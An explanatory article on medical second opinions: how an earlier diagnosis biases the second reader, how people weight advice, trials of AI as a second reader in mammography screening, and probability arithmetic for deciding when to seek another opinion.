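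Pathologists who saw a diagnosis more severe than their own first one were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe diagnosis as those who saw none. If 20% would have moved up anyway, about 30% would do so after seeing the more severe diagnosis. Those who saw a less severe diagnosis were 1.38 times as likely to move down. Pathologists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them showed similar trends. Some pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

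Seeing an earlier diagnosis might also move a reader from a wrong answer to the right one, so the trial doesn't show that doctors should never see one. And because the researchers always showed a diagnosis that conflicted with the reader's own, the average second opinion is probably less affected than these figures suggest. But the influence matters most when the two doctors would otherwise disagree, because a patient seeks a second opinion partly to find out whether they do. Kathleen Kerr, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington that the effects may have been large because the biopsies were so hard to diagnose, but that second opinions matter most in hard cases.

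Seeing the first opinion can make the second doctor more accurate while making his opinion less useful as a check on the first. Suppose the first doctor is right 80% of the time and the second, working alone, 60% of the time. If the second copies the first in half the cases, he will be right 70% of the time. But when the two agree, their answer will be only 82% likely to be right, compared with 86% if he had worked alone. A hospital that will act only on the second opinion may therefore want him to see the first, but a patient who will combine the two should want him to work alone.

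Doctors also have social reasons to agree. In interviews with 26 Dutch cancer specialists, cited by Jahanzeb, some said they avoided mentioning minor disagreements with the first doctor to protect their relationship with a colleague who refers patients to them. The patient is left thinking that the two doctors fully agree. Asking "Is there anything you would have done differently?" may get a more informative answer than asking whether the first doctor was right.

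### How people use advice

The person receiving a second opinion can also misjudge its value. In experiments published in 2000, the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimates and let them revise their own. Researchers measure the influence of advice as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

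If someone guesses 1850, hears 1870 and settles on 1856, the weight of the advice is 6/20, or 30%. That was roughly the average in these experiments, even though people had no general reason to think their own guesses were better. A later meta-analysis of 129 datasets by Phoebe Bailey and colleagues found an average of 39%. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that people give their own opinion more weight because they know the reasons behind it but usually not the reasons behind the adviser's.

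Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found that many people either keep their own estimate or adopt the other person's, although averaging the two would often have been more accurate. A partial shift in the average estimate therefore doesn't mean that each person moved partway.

Discounting advice does little harm when both people are equally good. Suppose each is typically wrong by 20 years, in either direction, and their errors are independent. Averaging the two estimates reduces the typical error to about 14 years, because the errors partly cancel, and giving the advice only 30% of the weight reduces it to about 15. But if the adviser is typically wrong by only 10 years, giving the advice 80% of the weight is best and reduces the typical error to 9 years. Someone who gives it 30% will typically be wrong by about 14. Discounting advice therefore does the most harm when the adviser is much better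 informed, as a doctor usually is.

These experiments are compatible with the skin trial, in which specialists were too easily influenced, because the same person can make both mistakes. If she moves 30% of the way towards every opinion, she gives too little weight to good advice, and her own opinion is no longer independent of the opinions she hears.

### AI as the second reader

Hospitals have tested AI as a second reader most thoroughly in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with an AI program that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, with the program's assessment to help them.

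*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early analysis of 80,033 women in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. They recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the detection rate was 29% higher with AI in the full trial of roughly 106,000 participants. The radiologists also did 44% fewer readings with AI.

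Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is how many women develop cancer between screenings, since the readers missed many of these cancers. In the trial results reported in January 2026, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that AI-supported reading was no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI. No trial has yet shown whether AI-supported reading reduces deaths.

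MASAI shows that one radiologist with this program can replace two radiologists for most mammograms. It doesn't measure what an independent AI opinion adds, because the radiologists could see the program's assessment. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the mammogram went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. This triple reading did better than ordinary double reading.

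The meeting matters because no simple voting rule suits screening. Suppose 6 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and two independent readers each flag 80% of the cancers and 5% of the healthy women. Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would catch 96% of the cancers but also bring back about 97 healthy women. Recalling only the women flagged by both would bring back 2 or 3 healthy women but miss more than a third of the cancers. It is better to have someone look again at every case that either reader flags before deciding whom to recall.

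A second reader is useful when its mistakes differ from the first reader's, and an AI program's mistakes may also differ from a radiologist's. In Norwegian data, the program used in MASAI gave its highest score to about 45% of the mammograms of women whose cancer appeared only between screenings. Radiologists had cleared all of these mammograms, though some of the tumours may not have been visible yet. If two radiologists trained in the same hospital tend to miss the same faint shadows, a program could add more than a third radiologist would.

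Results from one clinic may not carry over to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of AI systems reading mammograms on their own. On average, the systems scored a mammogram with cancer above one without about 89% of the time, but in a new setting that figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. The review supports AI as a second reader in screening programmes that test it locally first, and finds no adequate evidence for replacing radiologists altogether.

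AI advice can also sway the doctor who sees it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, once alone and once with AI advice. The advice improved their accuracy overall. But wrong advice overturned judgements the experts had got right alone, at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but seemed to make the resulting errors worse. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

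### When to ask, and when to stop

Under the cost-of-checking rule, a second opinion is worth having only if it could change what the patient does. Even an opinion that contradicts the first may not do that. In the earlier example, an unnecessary operation did 40 units of harm and untreated disease did 100. Once the surgeon recommends the operation, the patient is 90% likely to need it. If an equally good surgeon then advises against it, the probability drops back to 50%, but she should still have the operation, because it would do 20 units of harm on average and refusing would do 50.

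If the first surgeon advises against the operation, the same second opinion is worth getting. There is an 18% chance that the second surgeon will recommend the operation, and the patient should then have it. Asking him reduces her expected harm by 0.18 × 30 = 5.4 units. On these figures, good news needs checking more than bad news, because a missed disease does more harm than a needless operation, yet people often seek a second opinion after bad news. If the operation were more dangerous than the disease, bad news would need checking more.

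The patient told to have the operation can still benefit from seeing a better surgeon, or someone who offers other treatments. If the second surgeon recommended the operation to 98% of patients who needed it and 2% of those who didn't, his advice against it would reduce the probability that she needs it to about 16%, and she should refuse. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, most of the expected benefit came from a different treatment for the same disease. A patient can therefore get more from a specialist in her condition, or from a doctor who doesn't perform the operation, than from another surgeon with the same training. She should also ask the first doctor how long she can safely wait.

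Some people don't ask for a second opinion because they fear offending their doctor. The American Medical Association advises physicians not to take the request as an insult, in *Second opinions are a good idea—but there are caveats*.

She should give the second doctor all the evidence but, if possible, hold back the first doctor's conclusion. UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?* reports that Elmore recommends this for anyone who wants an independent diagnosis. The second doctor still needs the evidence. Binmadi and colleagues, for example, mention a bone disease that a pathologist can identify only by knowing that the patient has an overactive parathyroid gland. A hospital can send the slides, scans and medical history first, then the earlier report once the second doctor has written down an opinion. The two doctors can then discuss any difference, which often reveals that one of them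 had a test result the other hadn't seen.

If the doctors still disagree and the decision can't wait, the patient has to choose even if she suspends judgement about who is right. When one doctor is more reliable on this kind of question, the patient should lean towards that doctor's opinion, but not too heavily. A specialist who is right 90% of the time will be right in only 69% of her disagreements with a doctor who is right 80% of the time. If the patient can't tell which doctor is more reliable, she should base her choice on which mistake would be worse and which she could undo.

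The patient whose two dermatologists disagreed about a mole has an easy decision. If the dermatologists are equally reliable, their opinions cancel out and her estimated risk is unchanged. Suppose 1 in 20 moles like hers is a melanoma, and leaving a melanoma in place is 200 times as bad as a small scar. Leaving the mole then has an expected harm of 0.05 × 200 = 10 scars, while removing it causes one, so she should have it removed. A laboratory can then examine it, which will tell her more than a third dermatologist could.

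A third opinion is most useful when the first two conflict. If all three doctors are independent and right 80% of the time, the third opinion raises her confidence in the diagnosis it supports from 50% to 80%. When the first two agree, a third that also agrees raises her confidence only from 94% to 98%. If one case in ten misleads every doctor, as in the table, a third matching opinion leaves her confidence at 86%, the same as after two. New evidence, such as a fresh biopsy, would then help her more than showing the old slides to another doctor.

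It also helps to decide in advance how many doctors to see. If each doctor independently has a 20% chance of wrongly telling a patient that she can avoid an operation she needs, the chance that at least one of five will say so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Suppose the first four say she needs the operation and the fifth says she doesn't. If she remembers only the fifth opinion, she will think it 80% likely that she can avoid surgery, when all five together make it about 98% likely that she needs it.
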